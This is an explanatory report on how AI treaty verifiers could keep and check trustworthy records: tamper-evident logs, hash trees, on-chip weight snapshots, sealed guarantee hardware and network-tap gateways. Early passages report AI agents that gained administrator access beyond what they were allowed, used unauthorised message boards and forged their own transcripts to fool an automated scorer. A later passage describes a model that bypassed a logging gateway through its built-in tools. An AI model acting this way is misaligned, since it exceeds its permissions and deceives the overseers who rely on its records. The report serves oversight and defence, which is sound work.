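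The researchers also checked the two sets of records against each other. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim, because even if they had found every message, around 3% of the others could have come from agents missing from the dataset. Many transcripts also had gaps, partly because resets of the agents' software environments had erased recent entries. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their transcripts contain a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

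That coverage depended on OpenAI's cooperation. For the first two visits, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the limitations, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. The researchers considerably expanded and revised their report because of the new transcripts. An operator with something to hide could have provided only the first set, so a treaty should let the verifier choose the search criteria.

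The agents, not OpenAI, had falsified some of the entries. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task honestly. Some of them found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one case, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such entries. All the false entries the researchers found were small, obvious experiments, but the researchers could not rule out better forgeries. An honest operator might therefore unknowingly hand over a false log if the AI system can interfere with the software that records its actions.

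The researchers also thought it unlikely that agents had deleted messages from the board, but they could not rule it out, because OpenAI copied the board only on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to machines that ran it. They never learned why a large share of the agents stopped at about the same time on 12 July. OpenAI assured them that the transcripts were unredacted, and they saw no sign of redaction, but they had no independent copy to compare them with.

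The investigation also did not cover how training produced this behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to examine whether particular training runs encouraged it, and acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. The investigators would need the training records as well as the transcripts.

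### Privacy, trade secrets and the length of retention

Users tell AI systems about their illnesses, debts and unreleased products. If a log is kept so that a verifier can search it in five years, a thief, a court or a government can search it too. The EU AI Act partly accounts for this conflict between keeping logs and protecting privacy, since data-protection law can override its six-month minimum retention period.

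Trade secrets also limit what outsiders can see. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report on the July attack. It allowed thirty snippets of the agents' raw reasoning, down from over 100 in the researchers' private report, and withheld some figures on the size of the data. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where their report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But these researchers were American and OpenAI had invited them. A Chinese inspector would probably learn much less, unless there were a way to test the records without revealing their contents.

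One compromise is to keep the sensitive contents of the log briefly and their hashes, which take up little space, for years. The operator then needs to keep the contents only until the verifier has chosen her sample. If she draws 300 entries at random every month, the operator could delete the contents of the rest after each check, and she would still have a 95% chance of catching a log in which 1% of the entries are false. Users might also want proof that the operator had deleted their data, which is a separate technical problem.

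This works for routine checks but less well for investigations. OpenAI has said that its agents were using unauthorised message boards during training in May, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had deleted its transcripts after a month, most of the evidence from May would have been gone before anyone investigated the attack, and the hashes could not have restored it.

Different logs can be kept for different lengths of time. A scheduler's entry for a month's work by 2,048 chips is a few lines long and contains no conversations, so an operator could keep it for ten years at almost no cost. The weights and training data are more valuable to a thief, but they could stay in a sealed store on the developer's premises, where inspectors would examine them as the METR and Redwood researchers examined the transcripts. The case for early deletion is strongest for prompts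 and answers, because users are not parties to the agreement.

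## Making a log tamper-evident

An operator that keeps its logs for years could rewrite them during that time. Sending the verifier a hash of the January log on 1 February would let the verifier detect later edits, but the operator could still change entries before then, and the verifier would need the whole file to check a single entry. Hash chains and hash trees reduce both problems.

### Hash chains

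In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If $e_i$ is the text of entry $i$ and $H$ is the hash function, the hash of that entry is

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i).$$

The latest hash therefore depends on every entry so far. Suppose a job scheduler writes three entries:

1. 3 March: job 71 starts on 2,048 chips.
2. 4 March: job 72 starts on 512 chips.
3. 2 April: job 71 ends.

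If the operator later changes 2,048 to 204, the hash of entry 1 no longer matches the copy in entry 2. If it deletes entry 2, entry 3 contains the hash of an entry that no longer exists. But deleting entry 3 leaves no trace, because nothing comes after it. The operator could also change entry 1 and recompute every later hash, which would produce a valid chain. A hash chain therefore protects a log only if somebody else holds a recent hash. A verifier who received $h_3$ on 2 April would notice any of these changes.

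*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) traces linked hashes to Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who proposed them in 1991 as a way to date documents. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey later designed a log for a computer that an intruder might take over. Their software replaces its secret key after every entry and destroys the old one, so the intruder can falsify new entries but can't alter earlier ones without detection. This design would suit a company whose own AI agents gain administrator access, as OpenAI's did in July. It is less useful to a treaty verifier, because an operator that kept a copy of the first key could recompute all the others.

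### Hash trees

With a hash tree, or Merkle tree, the operator can prove that an entry belongs to the log without showing the rest. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash remains, called the root. For eight entries the tree looks like this:

```
                  root
             /            \
         1–4                5–8*
        /    \             /    \
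     1–2*     3–4       5–6      7–8
     /  \     /  \      /  \     /  \
    1    2   3    4*   5    6   7    8
```

Suppose the verifier holds the root and asks for entry 3. The operator sends her the entry and the three hashes marked with asterisks. She then:

1. hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the hash of entry 4, which gives the hash for 3–4;
2. combines this with the hash for 1–2, which gives the hash for 1–4;
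3. combines this with the hash for 5–8, which should give the root.

If her result matches the root she holds, entry 3 was in the log when the operator committed to it. If the operator has since changed even one character of the entry, her result will not match.

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of $n$ entries needs about $\log_2 n$ hashes. For a billion entries, that is 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, built such a log for AI agents and measured proofs of 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, at 10,000 entries. A verifier who draws 300 entries at random from a billion would need less than 300 kilobytes of hashes in addition to the entries.

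The operator also has to commit to the number of entries, or it could deny that entry 417 exists. Beshane's prototype does this by signing a statement for each batch of entries. The statement contains the root, the number of entries, the first and last sequence numbers and the hash of the previous batch's statement.

A hash tree also lets the operator prove that the log has only been added to. Suppose the verifier holds the root of the first four entries and the log now has eight. The operator sends her the hash of entries 5–8, and she combines it with her old root. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries are unchanged.

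Seyedkazemi Ardebili credits Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach with tree data structures that make both kinds of proof short. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to confirm a website's identity, brought these trees into use across the internet. It now covers billions of certificates, so the size of an AI company's logs should not be an obstacle.

### Signatures, timestamps and witnesses

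If the operator signs each root, it can't later claim that someone else produced it. In Beshane's prototype, the operator gives a customer who sends a request a signed receipt, and the customer can later demand the matching log entry. This can expose a missing entry, but nobody outside the company would hold a receipt for a secret training run. A signed entry can still be false. Seyedkazemi Ardebili concedes that whoever controls his system's key can sign a false record, and that no later check will detect it.

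The operator's signature doesn't prove when the root was signed, because the operator sets its own clock. To prove the date, the operator can send the root to an outside timestamp authority, which adds the time and signs both. Suppose an operator skips a required safety test in January, then in June writes an entry claiming that the test took place in January. The root from 31 January doesn't cover the new entry. The operator can build a new January log that does, but an honest authority will stamp its root with a date in June.

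An operator that sends a root for timestamping every hour has up to an hour to rewrite an entry. Timestamps also show only when an entry was written, not when the event it describes happened.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes timestamps from providers approved under EU law, which presumes that data stamped this way are intact. The design is still being built and has no measurements. China and the United States would not have to accept a European presumption, so the parties to an agreement might have an authority on each side stamp every root.

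An operator could also keep two logs. It might show its own government a log that includes a forbidden training run and show foreign inspectors one that omits it. Each log would have a valid chain, and a timestamp authority might stamp both roots without noticing. Independent witnesses can detect this by comparing the roots they received for the same period. Two different roots with the operator's signature would prove that it cheated. Zhang points out that this works only if at least two verifiers make the comparison.

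Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, added these protections one at a time to a log of 10,000 artificial agent actions. They tried each kind of tampering at ten places in the log and counted how often their software detected it.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and tree | Chain, tree and published roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an entry | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
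| Deleting an entry | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swapping entries | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Keeping a second version | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain missed only changes to the last entry. But the middle columns overstate how much tampering would be detected under a treaty, because the simulated tamperer did not recompute the later hashes. At the speed Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, an operator could recompute a chain of 10,000 entries in about half a second. If the operator did this, only the results in the last column would apply.

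They publish their roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. They project that publishing one root for every 100 entries would cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a secondary network and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They argue that a blockchain is justified when the parties have not agreed on a neutral intermediary, but that an agreed auditor may otherwise be simpler and cheaper. Two governments with a verification agreement can send each other the roots directly.

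### Erasing personal data

If a user asks a company to delete a conversation, deleting its log entry would break the chain. The company can avoid this by storing the conversation separately and putting only its hash in the chain.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) uses this method in a gateway that decides which actions an AI agent may take. After the retention period, the software clears the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their hashes and the gateway's decisions. Every link in the chain still verifies, and the software adds a new entry recording the erasure. The verifier can then see that an entry existed and what the gateway decided, but nobody can recover what the user wrote, provided the company also deletes the random number it added to any easily guessed text before hashing.

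Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key, so an auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. The software derives these keys from a key for the whole batch. Anyone with the batch key can therefore still read an entry after its own key is deleted, by deriving that key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether destroying keys satisfies European data-protection law, which may depend on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining data reveal.

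An operator could misuse erasure to remove incriminating entries. The verifier would still see how many entries it had erased and when, so the agreement could treat any erasure before she draws her sample as a failed check. Corrections need a similar rule. In Racioppi's design, the operator corrects a mistake by adding a new entry that refers to the old one, and nobody edits the old entry.

### A registry of chip transfers

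The same structure would work for a chip registry. Each sale, move, failure or destruction would be an entry in a hash tree, and every party to the agreement would receive the root each day. If the world's 20 million AI chips had five entries each, the registry would have 100 million entries, and 27 hashes would be enough to prove that any one of them was included. A buyer in Malaysia could prove that its purchase was in the registry without learning what its competitors had bought.

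Suppose a dealer loses track of eight chips in June and persuades the registry to add an entry saying that they were destroyed in March. Other countries would already hold the March roots, which don't cover the entry, so they could tell that it was added later. The registry would also find it hard to show China one owner for a chip and the United States another, because the two governments could compare roots.

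The tree proves that an entry exists, but not that it is the latest one for a chip. A company that bought 800 chips in January and resold them in May could still produce a valid proof of the January purchase. The registry therefore needs another tree, sorted by serial number, that contains only the current entry for each chip. Because this tree is sorted, the registry can also prove that a serial number is missing by showing that two adjacent entries have serial numbers below and above it.

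Even with these measures, a shell company could have confirmed a false delivery. The tree would have preserved the false entry, which might help investigators later.

### Prototypes for AI agents

Researchers built several such logs for AI agents in 2026, and hashing adds little computing time. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder takes about 48 microseconds per entry, compared with 20 for a plain log. At that rate, logging a billion actions a day would take one processor core about 13 hours and use 512 gigabytes of storage. The agents' own work takes far longer than logging it, since a single model call took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds in Kodathala's tests.

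| Prototype | Measured cost | Tampering detected in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry (plain log: 20 microseconds, 272 bytes) | Changes, deletions, swaps and second versions |
| Zhang | 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action | A changed entry in a log of five |
| Beshane | 97 milliseconds to build and sign a tree of 100,000 entries | Altered records, gaps in numbering, forged signatures |
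| Seyedkazemi Ardebili | At most 62 uploads a second in a test with 314 machines | Three kinds of tampering |
| Kodathala | No separate figure for logging | Changes and deletions |

Some of the software is not ready for large logs. Zhang's prototype takes 19 milliseconds to produce a proof for a log of 10,000 entries because it loads every hash first, and a test with 100,000 entries was impractical. Better programming should fix this. The perfect detection rates are less informative than they look, because the developers tested their own systems, mostly against the kinds of tampering their mathematics is designed to detect. None of these tests covers an operator that leaves an action out of the log.

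### Why an intact log may be incomplete

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries, and it is complete if it contains everything that happened. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates the difference with an invented firm whose AI agent sends emails. The agent's log is signed and its hash chain verifies. It records three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway delivered four. The log alone cannot show whether the agent sent the fourth outside its logging software, the log dropped the entry, or a person used the agent's account.

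Zhao proves that this problem has no cryptographic solution. Suppose a company claims that every training run on its chips stayed below the agreed limit, and the verifier has only the company's own log. The log would be the same whether the claim is true or the company also carried out a run above the limit and never logged it. Any rule for judging the log must therefore give the same verdict in both cases. Since "true" and "false" would each be wrong in one of them, a rule that never makes a mistake has to return "undecidable".

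Signatures, hash chains and outside timestamps don't help a verifier detect an omitted run, because they cover only the entries that the company submitted, and those are the same whether or not it left out a run. The proof assumes that the company can leave out a run without affecting any record it doesn't control. Reading the log doesn't help even a verifier who would accept a probability instead of certainty, because a cheater's log looks just like an honest one.

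The same log can still prove a violation, because a single authenticated entry for a run above the limit refutes the company's claim, even though no number of entries below the limit can confirm it.

### An experiment with false logs

Zhao cites an experiment by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*. They studied harnesses, the software that passes messages between a model and its tools and usually also writes the log. They gave one harness, aider, a hash chain over its own log and then modified aider to falsify the log. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 logs passed the hash-chain check, but a log kept outside the harness revealed the falsification in every run.

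The chain was bound to score zero because the harness falsified the log before computing the hashes. The outside log's perfect score should be interpreted more cautiously, since the researchers knew in advance what was false. They also ran harder tests. In one, the rules were fixed before the logs existed, and the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. In an earlier test with five log formats, it found 109 of 115 alterations.

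The outside log keeps one record of every message between the harness and the model, and another of every program that starts and every file that changes. Software compares the outside log with the harness's log. Anything found only in the outside log was left out of the harness's log, and anything found only in the harness's log was invented or changed. Both records are necessary. In 11 runs, a modified harness told the model that a failed software test had passed, so the false result also appeared in the recorded messages, but the record of programs still showed that the test had failed.

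Logs can be incomplete even when nobody cheats. An unmodified version of SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left some of the model's commands out of its log in 19 of 28 runs. When the model sent several commands at once, the harness rejected them and logged neither the commands nor the rejection. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system recorded every expected call to a model or tool, but only about 65% of all the kinds of evidence it was meant to capture.

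Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against an outside copy. Dai and colleagues made one alteration in each of 115 logs. One of the better AI readers flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the unaltered ones. Human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%, respectively. Two AI models could not tell logs with a missing reply from unaltered ones. This is a concern for investigations like the one at OpenAI, where outside researchers had AI agents do most of the reading.

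### Where to make the record

Where a record is made therefore matters more than the cryptography applied to it afterwards. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that none keeps a log that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. A log kept outside that software also needs a hash chain so that later edits can be detected, but it is useful because the software being monitored doesn't write it.

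The outside log must also be impossible to bypass. Kodathala connected two agent systems to his gateway but left their built-in tools switched on. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without going through the gateway, so the gateway didn't log it. Dai and colleagues prevented this in their stricter tests by giving each run a network whose only exit was through the logging software.

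In *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026), the platform that runs a training job keeps the record instead of the developer. The platform hashes the data, the settings and the finished model, then signs the result. But developers can use only a few approved training methods and can't run their own code, because doing so might let them falsify the record. A leading AI laboratory would be unlikely to accept this, because it changes its training code constantly.

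Dai and colleagues treated the harness as untrusted and assumed that whoever ran the outside log was honest. They also checked the log against the model provider's own copies of 708 calls to the model, all of which matched exactly. Under an AI agreement, the verifier can't assume the operator is honest. A company such as OpenAI may own the harness, the network, the training platform and the model service, so all of these records would be its own. The verifier needs a record from something the company can neither alter nor avoid using. The main options are the chip itself and recording devices on the cables around it.

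## Records made by the chip, and whether the chip can be trusted

Baker and colleagues argue that recording an operator's computations on the AI chip itself gives the verifier the clearest view, because every other method has to infer the work from outside the chip. But the operator owns the chip and keeps it in its own building, and the verifier may not trust the manufacturer either.

### Weight snapshots

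Shavit proposes that chips log the weights they are training. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its weights into shards, each a list of millions or billions of numbers, and give each chip one shard. These numbers change after every training step and depend on the data, the settings and every earlier step. Shavit finds it plausible, but has not proved, that an operator could not find a different, innocent training run that produces the same shard.

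The chip's firmware would take a snapshot in four steps:

1. It freezes the chip for a moment, at a random time.
2. It copies the shard to the operator's own storage.
3. It computes the hash of the shard.
4. It saves the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts.

If the time were predictable, the operator could swap in harmless weights just before the snapshot. The verifier receives only the hash.

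In Shavit's calculations, each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. More frequent snapshots would slow training, because the chips work in step and may all have to wait while one freezes to take its snapshot. The snapshots also have to be stored. If each one takes up 20 gigabytes, a quarter of an H100's memory, an operator with 100,000 chips would have to store about 200 terabytes of new snapshots a day at the ten-day rate.

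An inspector later picks chips at random and either visits them or has them sent to a neutral site after the operator has removed the storage drives. She checks each chip's serial number, reads the saved hashes and looks for signs of tampering. The operator then has to show which training run produced the shard behind each hash, and the verifier checks this by having part of the run repeated. Shavit would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do.

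### Calculating the number of inspections

Shavit's calculation has two steps. The first gives the chance, $q$, that a chip picked at random holds evidence of the run:

$$q = \frac{H}{a\,T\,C}\times\bigl(1-e^{-f\,T_m}\bigr).$$

The second gives the number of chips, $s$, to inspect in each period of $T_m$ days:

$$s \ge \frac{T_m}{T}\times\frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-q)}.$$

Here $P$ is the desired chance of catching the run, $H$ is the run's size in FLOP, and $T$ is its length in days. The operator has $C$ chips, each of which performs $a$ FLOP and takes $f$ snapshots a day.

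One of his examples is a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which he projects for a model with a trillion weights. An H100 at full speed performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so the run would occupy about 4,030 chips for a year, or 4% of the chips at an operator with 100,000. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of the chips in the run will take at least one in any 30 days. A chip picked at random then has a 3.8% chance of holding evidence of the run. The inspector needs to examine 60 chips over the year, or about five a month, for a 90% chance of catching the run.

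If the chips took a snapshot only every 100 days, an inspector would have to examine about 220 chips. This calculation cautiously assumes that the chips operate at full speed. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, the run would occupy about 10,000 chips, and 23 inspections would be enough.

A cheater gains little by training for longer on fewer chips, since inspectors then have more time to find those chips. Shavit estimates that this improves the chance of escape by less than 5%. Spreading the run across several companies helps the cheater more. If inspectors have to treat a world stock of 10 million chips as if it belonged to one operator, they need about 6,000 inspections a year for the same run.

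The formula also does not cover runs just above the legal limit. A snapshot from the first $H$ FLOP does not prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped there, so the calculation covers only runs that reach twice the limit. Shavit proposes setting $H$ at half the legal limit to fix this.

Two technical problems remain. The firmware has to find the weights, which is hard because different programs store them in different parts of memory, and Baker and colleagues add that an operator may disguise them. AI chips also run other work, such as climate models, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way for the firmware to tell such work from training. Until someone finds one, he would exempt some chips from logging. This is a serious weakness, because if about a tenth of the operator's chips were exempt, the operator could do the whole run in the example on them, even at a realistic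 speed.

### Secure boot and keys fixed at manufacture

Snapshots are useless if the operator can replace the firmware that takes them. Secure boot is meant to prevent this. When the chip starts, it checks the firmware's digital signature and runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. It must also reject old versions, because manufacturers have already signed firmware that logs nothing. Even then, an operator could train with the old version and install the new one shortly before an inspection. Shavit therefore suggests that chips attest in advance that they have been updated.

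Nvidia publishes few details of how its chips do this. Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the process by intercepting messages between an H100 and its software. A small security processor inside the chip starts first and checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware for a second processor, which manages the rest of the chip. The factory burns a unique identity key into the chip's fuses, where nobody can change it. Only one other security processor can read this key, and it appears to be the one that produces the chip's attestations. (Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software uses attestation only on newer chips, but the H100 has the hardware for it.)

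### What confidential computing was designed for

Confidential computing keeps data secret from the owner of the machine while the chip works on it. In Nvidia's version, data is encrypted when it travels between the server's main processor and the AI chip. The AI chip's own memory holds the data unencrypted, because the chip has to calculate with it, but a firewall blocks access from the rest of the machine.

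Confidential computing was designed for cloud customers, such as a bank that rents chips but doesn't want the cloud company to see its data. A draft from NIST, the US standards agency, covers this use: *Hardware-Enabled Security: Confidential Computing of Data in Cloud Workloads* (2026). Under an AI agreement, the verifier needs protection from both the chip's owner and its user, which may be the same company.

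Confidential computing could still help a verifier test a model without seeing its weights, while hiding the test questions from the operator. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute piloted such tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. A chip could also sign a certificate that a model was produced from particular code and data. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that such certificates make the record of a job harder to falsify but don't stop the operator from running another job without one. To record every job, the chip would need firmware that always logs and that the operator can't switch off.

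Nvidia has offered confidential computing since the H100 generation. Huawei, Google and the British chip designer Graphcore have introduced their own versions or announced plans to, according to Baker and colleagues. No chipmaker appears to offer firmware that takes the snapshots Shavit proposes.

It is also unclear how well the existing features work across the thousands of chips in a large training run. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that Nvidia's confidential computing supported only one AI chip at a time, but he relied on an older report. Gu and colleagues describe support for several chips as a newer feature that was not available on the machine they tested.

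Physical access is the bigger problem for a treaty. Nvidia's security model does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to read the connections inside. Researchers have published physical attacks that defeat confidential computing on some processors. Flaws that can be exploited without physical access are also common. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these features. A manufacturer can fix some flaws with new firmware, but it cannot remove a flaw in the circuits of a chip it has already made.

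Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access can defeat a chip's security. He relies on inspectors to notice the tampering, since most such attacks leave damage that is very hard to hide.

### Guarantee processors and sealed enclosures

A separate device could do the checking instead. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) set out an early version of this idea, which Petrie and Aarne develop in a study for ARIA, a British government research funder. In their design, a guarantee processor monitors the AI chip and checks its work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering. The processor could sign a statement that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing anything else about the run. It would accept new rules only if enough of the parties named in advance had approved them.

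Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add such checks.

| Change | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Build the guarantee processor into the chip | Best access to data; hard to remove | Takes years and doesn't help with existing chips |
| Attach a separate device | Could work with existing chips | Easier to disconnect or deceive |
| Update the chip's firmware | Quicker than new hardware | Needs the manufacturer's help and relies on the chip's existing security |
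| Run software on the server's main processor | Quickest | The operator can run other software instead |

By one estimate, manufacturers would need one to four years to add a guarantee processor to all leading chip designs. Older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, the transition would finish between 2030 and 2034.

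The separate device would be most secure if all data entering or leaving the AI chip had to pass through it. It would then work even if the chip were untrustworthy, and would need little information about how the chip works. The device could also encrypt the data. Petrie and Aarne calculate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links to neighbouring chips would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's own.

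Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* instead proposes putting a small chip underneath the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), where it could take snapshots of a model's weights without relying on the AI chip's firmware. One design could work with several makers' AI chips because they use the same memory standard. However, the verifier would have to trust the memory makers, which may be difficult once China produces its own HBM.

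A tamper-evident enclosure shows whether anyone has opened it, and could surround a single chip, a server or a whole rack. For example, its walls could contain a fine wire mesh whose electrical properties change if someone drills through it. The device could derive its secret key from those properties, so that damaging the mesh would destroy the key and leave the device unable to sign attestations.

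A tamper-responsive enclosure permanently disables the chip if it detects tampering, perhaps by sending a high voltage through it. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking past work. A promise about future work requires a tamper-responsive enclosure, because a country that left the agreement could otherwise open the enclosures and use the chips freely. But a chip that destroys itself contains a kill switch, which both Nvidia and China have objected to, and a false alarm would cost the owner about $30,000.

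Heat and repairs make sealing AI chips difficult. One chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the walls of the enclosure. If 0.45% of chips need replacing each year, as at the American supercomputing centre, a sealed rack of 72 chips has about a 28% chance of needing a repair within a year. Operators would have to include spare chips in each rack or have an inspector present whenever they open it.

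Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures. They knew of only four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware, and none was an AI chip. However, to hide the run in Shavit's example, a cheater would have to open thousands of enclosures without leaving a trace, and inspectors who check a random sample need to find only one that shows signs of tampering.

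None of these designs is ready. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, but the only prototype they mentioned measures power use. A year later, Ansari said the approach still needed research and development. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends starting with existing open-source security chips, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, and with a simple claim, the number of FLOP used in training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects its new hardware laboratory to release a first design profile in late 2026 and support proof-of-concept systems later.

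### Who vouches for the chip

A guarantee processor is also a chip that somebody has to design and manufacture. A US verifier may fear that Huawei has designed its chips so that logging can be switched off, or that a Chinese operator has altered them after delivery. A Chinese operator may fear that Nvidia has added a hidden circuit that leaks the operator's data.

There is little public evidence on how common such alterations are. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* cites a 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* report that Chinese spies had put backdoors into motherboards used by prominent customers, all of whom strongly denied it. Most reports of hardware backdoors have ended in similar disputes.

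An article in Communications of the ACM distinguishes hidden changes to a chip's layout, counterfeit chips and extra chips added to a device. Each could happen at a different point between design and delivery.

| Stage | Possible alteration | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The designer includes a hidden circuit | Outsiders study the published design |
| Fabrication | The foundry changes the layout | Inspectors scan finished chips and compare them with the design |
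| Packaging and testing | Someone substitutes a counterfeit | The chip proves its identity with its key |
| Server assembly | Someone adds another chip | Inspectors open the server and compare it with the parts list |

Many companies have an opportunity to interfere with a chip before delivery. According to Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, as many as ten parties may handle it during packaging, testing and other steps. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) grades how severe an attack could be if companies in the supply chain work together. A verifier should probably assume the worst case, because a government could order its chip designers, foundries and packaging plants to cooperate.

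Checking finished chips is expensive. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes, assumes that any inspection destroys the chip. If a cheater had altered 4,000 of an operator's 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to destroy about 75 for a 95% chance of finding an altered one, at a cost of $2.25 million. A foundry that changed the master pattern would alter every chip made from it, so inspecting a single chip could reveal the change.

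This assumes that the inspectors can recognise the alteration. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and Baker and colleagues say that matching a scanned chip to its design is an unsolved problem. A simpler device would be easier to check. Ansari describes a proposed circuit for checking digital licences that needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Nvidia might also be more willing to let Chinese experts examine a small security chip than its main processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with randomly chosen chips. Three processors from different manufacturers could also run the same checks and follow the majority, so that one corrupt manufacturer could not decide the result.

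The chip's keys and firmware need similar safeguards. An attestation is only as reliable as the list of genuine public keys. The manufacturer normally keeps this list, and a dishonest one could add a fake device's key. Petrie and Aarne propose that every party that monitors production publish its own list, so outsiders can compare them. Firmware is harder to safeguard because whoever signs it controls what the chip logs. The manufacturer could sign a version that leaves forbidden runs out of the log, while a verifier with sole signing power could sign one that steals the operator's model. Requiring both signatures would prevent either from acting alone.

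In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) examine threats to chips from design through manufacturing, and the available countermeasures. They conclude that no single technique gives enough protection, so they recommend combining several and applying the strictest checks to the chips whose alteration would do the most harm. They also propose neutral third-party verification bodies, and ways for companies to share manufacturing data without revealing their secrets.

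Under an AI agreement, guarantee processors would be natural candidates for the strictest checks. The roughly 20 million AI chips already in use are harder to trust because no treaty inspector watched their production. If a verifier can't trust these chips to record their own work, it could instead measure that work from outside, through the data the chips exchange and the power they draw.

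## Records made outside the chip by network taps and power sensors

Current sensors on a chip's power cable and network taps, which copy or hash the traffic passing through a cable, produce records that don't depend on the chip's firmware to report accurately. A verifier can build this equipment herself and fit it to chips already in use. But equipment that reads an operator's network traffic could also send the operator's model or its users' conversations to a rival state. The operator therefore needs to know that the verifier learns only what the agreement allows, while the verifier needs assurance that the record can't be falsified by the operator.

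### A gateway for all data entering and leaving

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway meant to satisfy both sides. It would sit on the links between a data centre and the outside world, which would have to be the only route for data in or out. Data centres usually decrypt incoming traffic near the entrance, and the gateway would be placed just after that point, where prompts and answers are readable. If the operator also encrypts its internal traffic, the gateway would hash the encrypted version and the operator would have to store the keys.

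Networks send data in packets, each with a header that works like the address on an envelope. For traffic leaving the data centre, the gateway would do four things:

1. It overwrites the parts of the header that a sender can choose freely, because they could contain a hidden message.
2. It holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, because the timing could carry a message too.
3. It hashes the packet's contents, usually together with those of many other packets.
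4. It sends the packet to its destination and the hash to the verifier.

The operator stores the contents and records which prompts and answers went into each hash. The verifier can later pick any hash and demand the data behind it. A separate facility would then re-run the declared work to check whether it produces the same data.

Zhao pointed out that a company's own log looks the same whether or not the company left out a forbidden run. The gateway solves part of this problem, because the operator doesn't write its record and so can't leave out anything that passes through. But the operator could still train a forbidden model inside the data centre and keep it there, and the gateway would have nothing to hash until the results left the building. Taps on the cables between chips could record data from the computation itself, but Cankaya and colleagues leave such taps to later work. Their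 present design is mainly for data centres that answer customers' requests.

### How each side checks the other's equipment

The verifier's own processor does the hashing, so it has to read the traffic. It can send data out only through one optical fibre, which the operator monitors with a splitter, a glass component that divides a light signal into two copies. One copy goes to the verifier and the other to the operator. The operator has the same traffic and can compute the same hashes, so it would notice if the processor sent anything else. The splitter contains no processor, so neither side has to worry about a hidden circuit in it.

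The operator also controls a device that releases the hashes at regular times, to keep the verifier's processor from signaling through their timing. A second splitter, after this device, lets the verifier's processor check that the operator hasn't altered the hashes. Both sides receive each hash at almost the same time, so each can record the time on its own clock.

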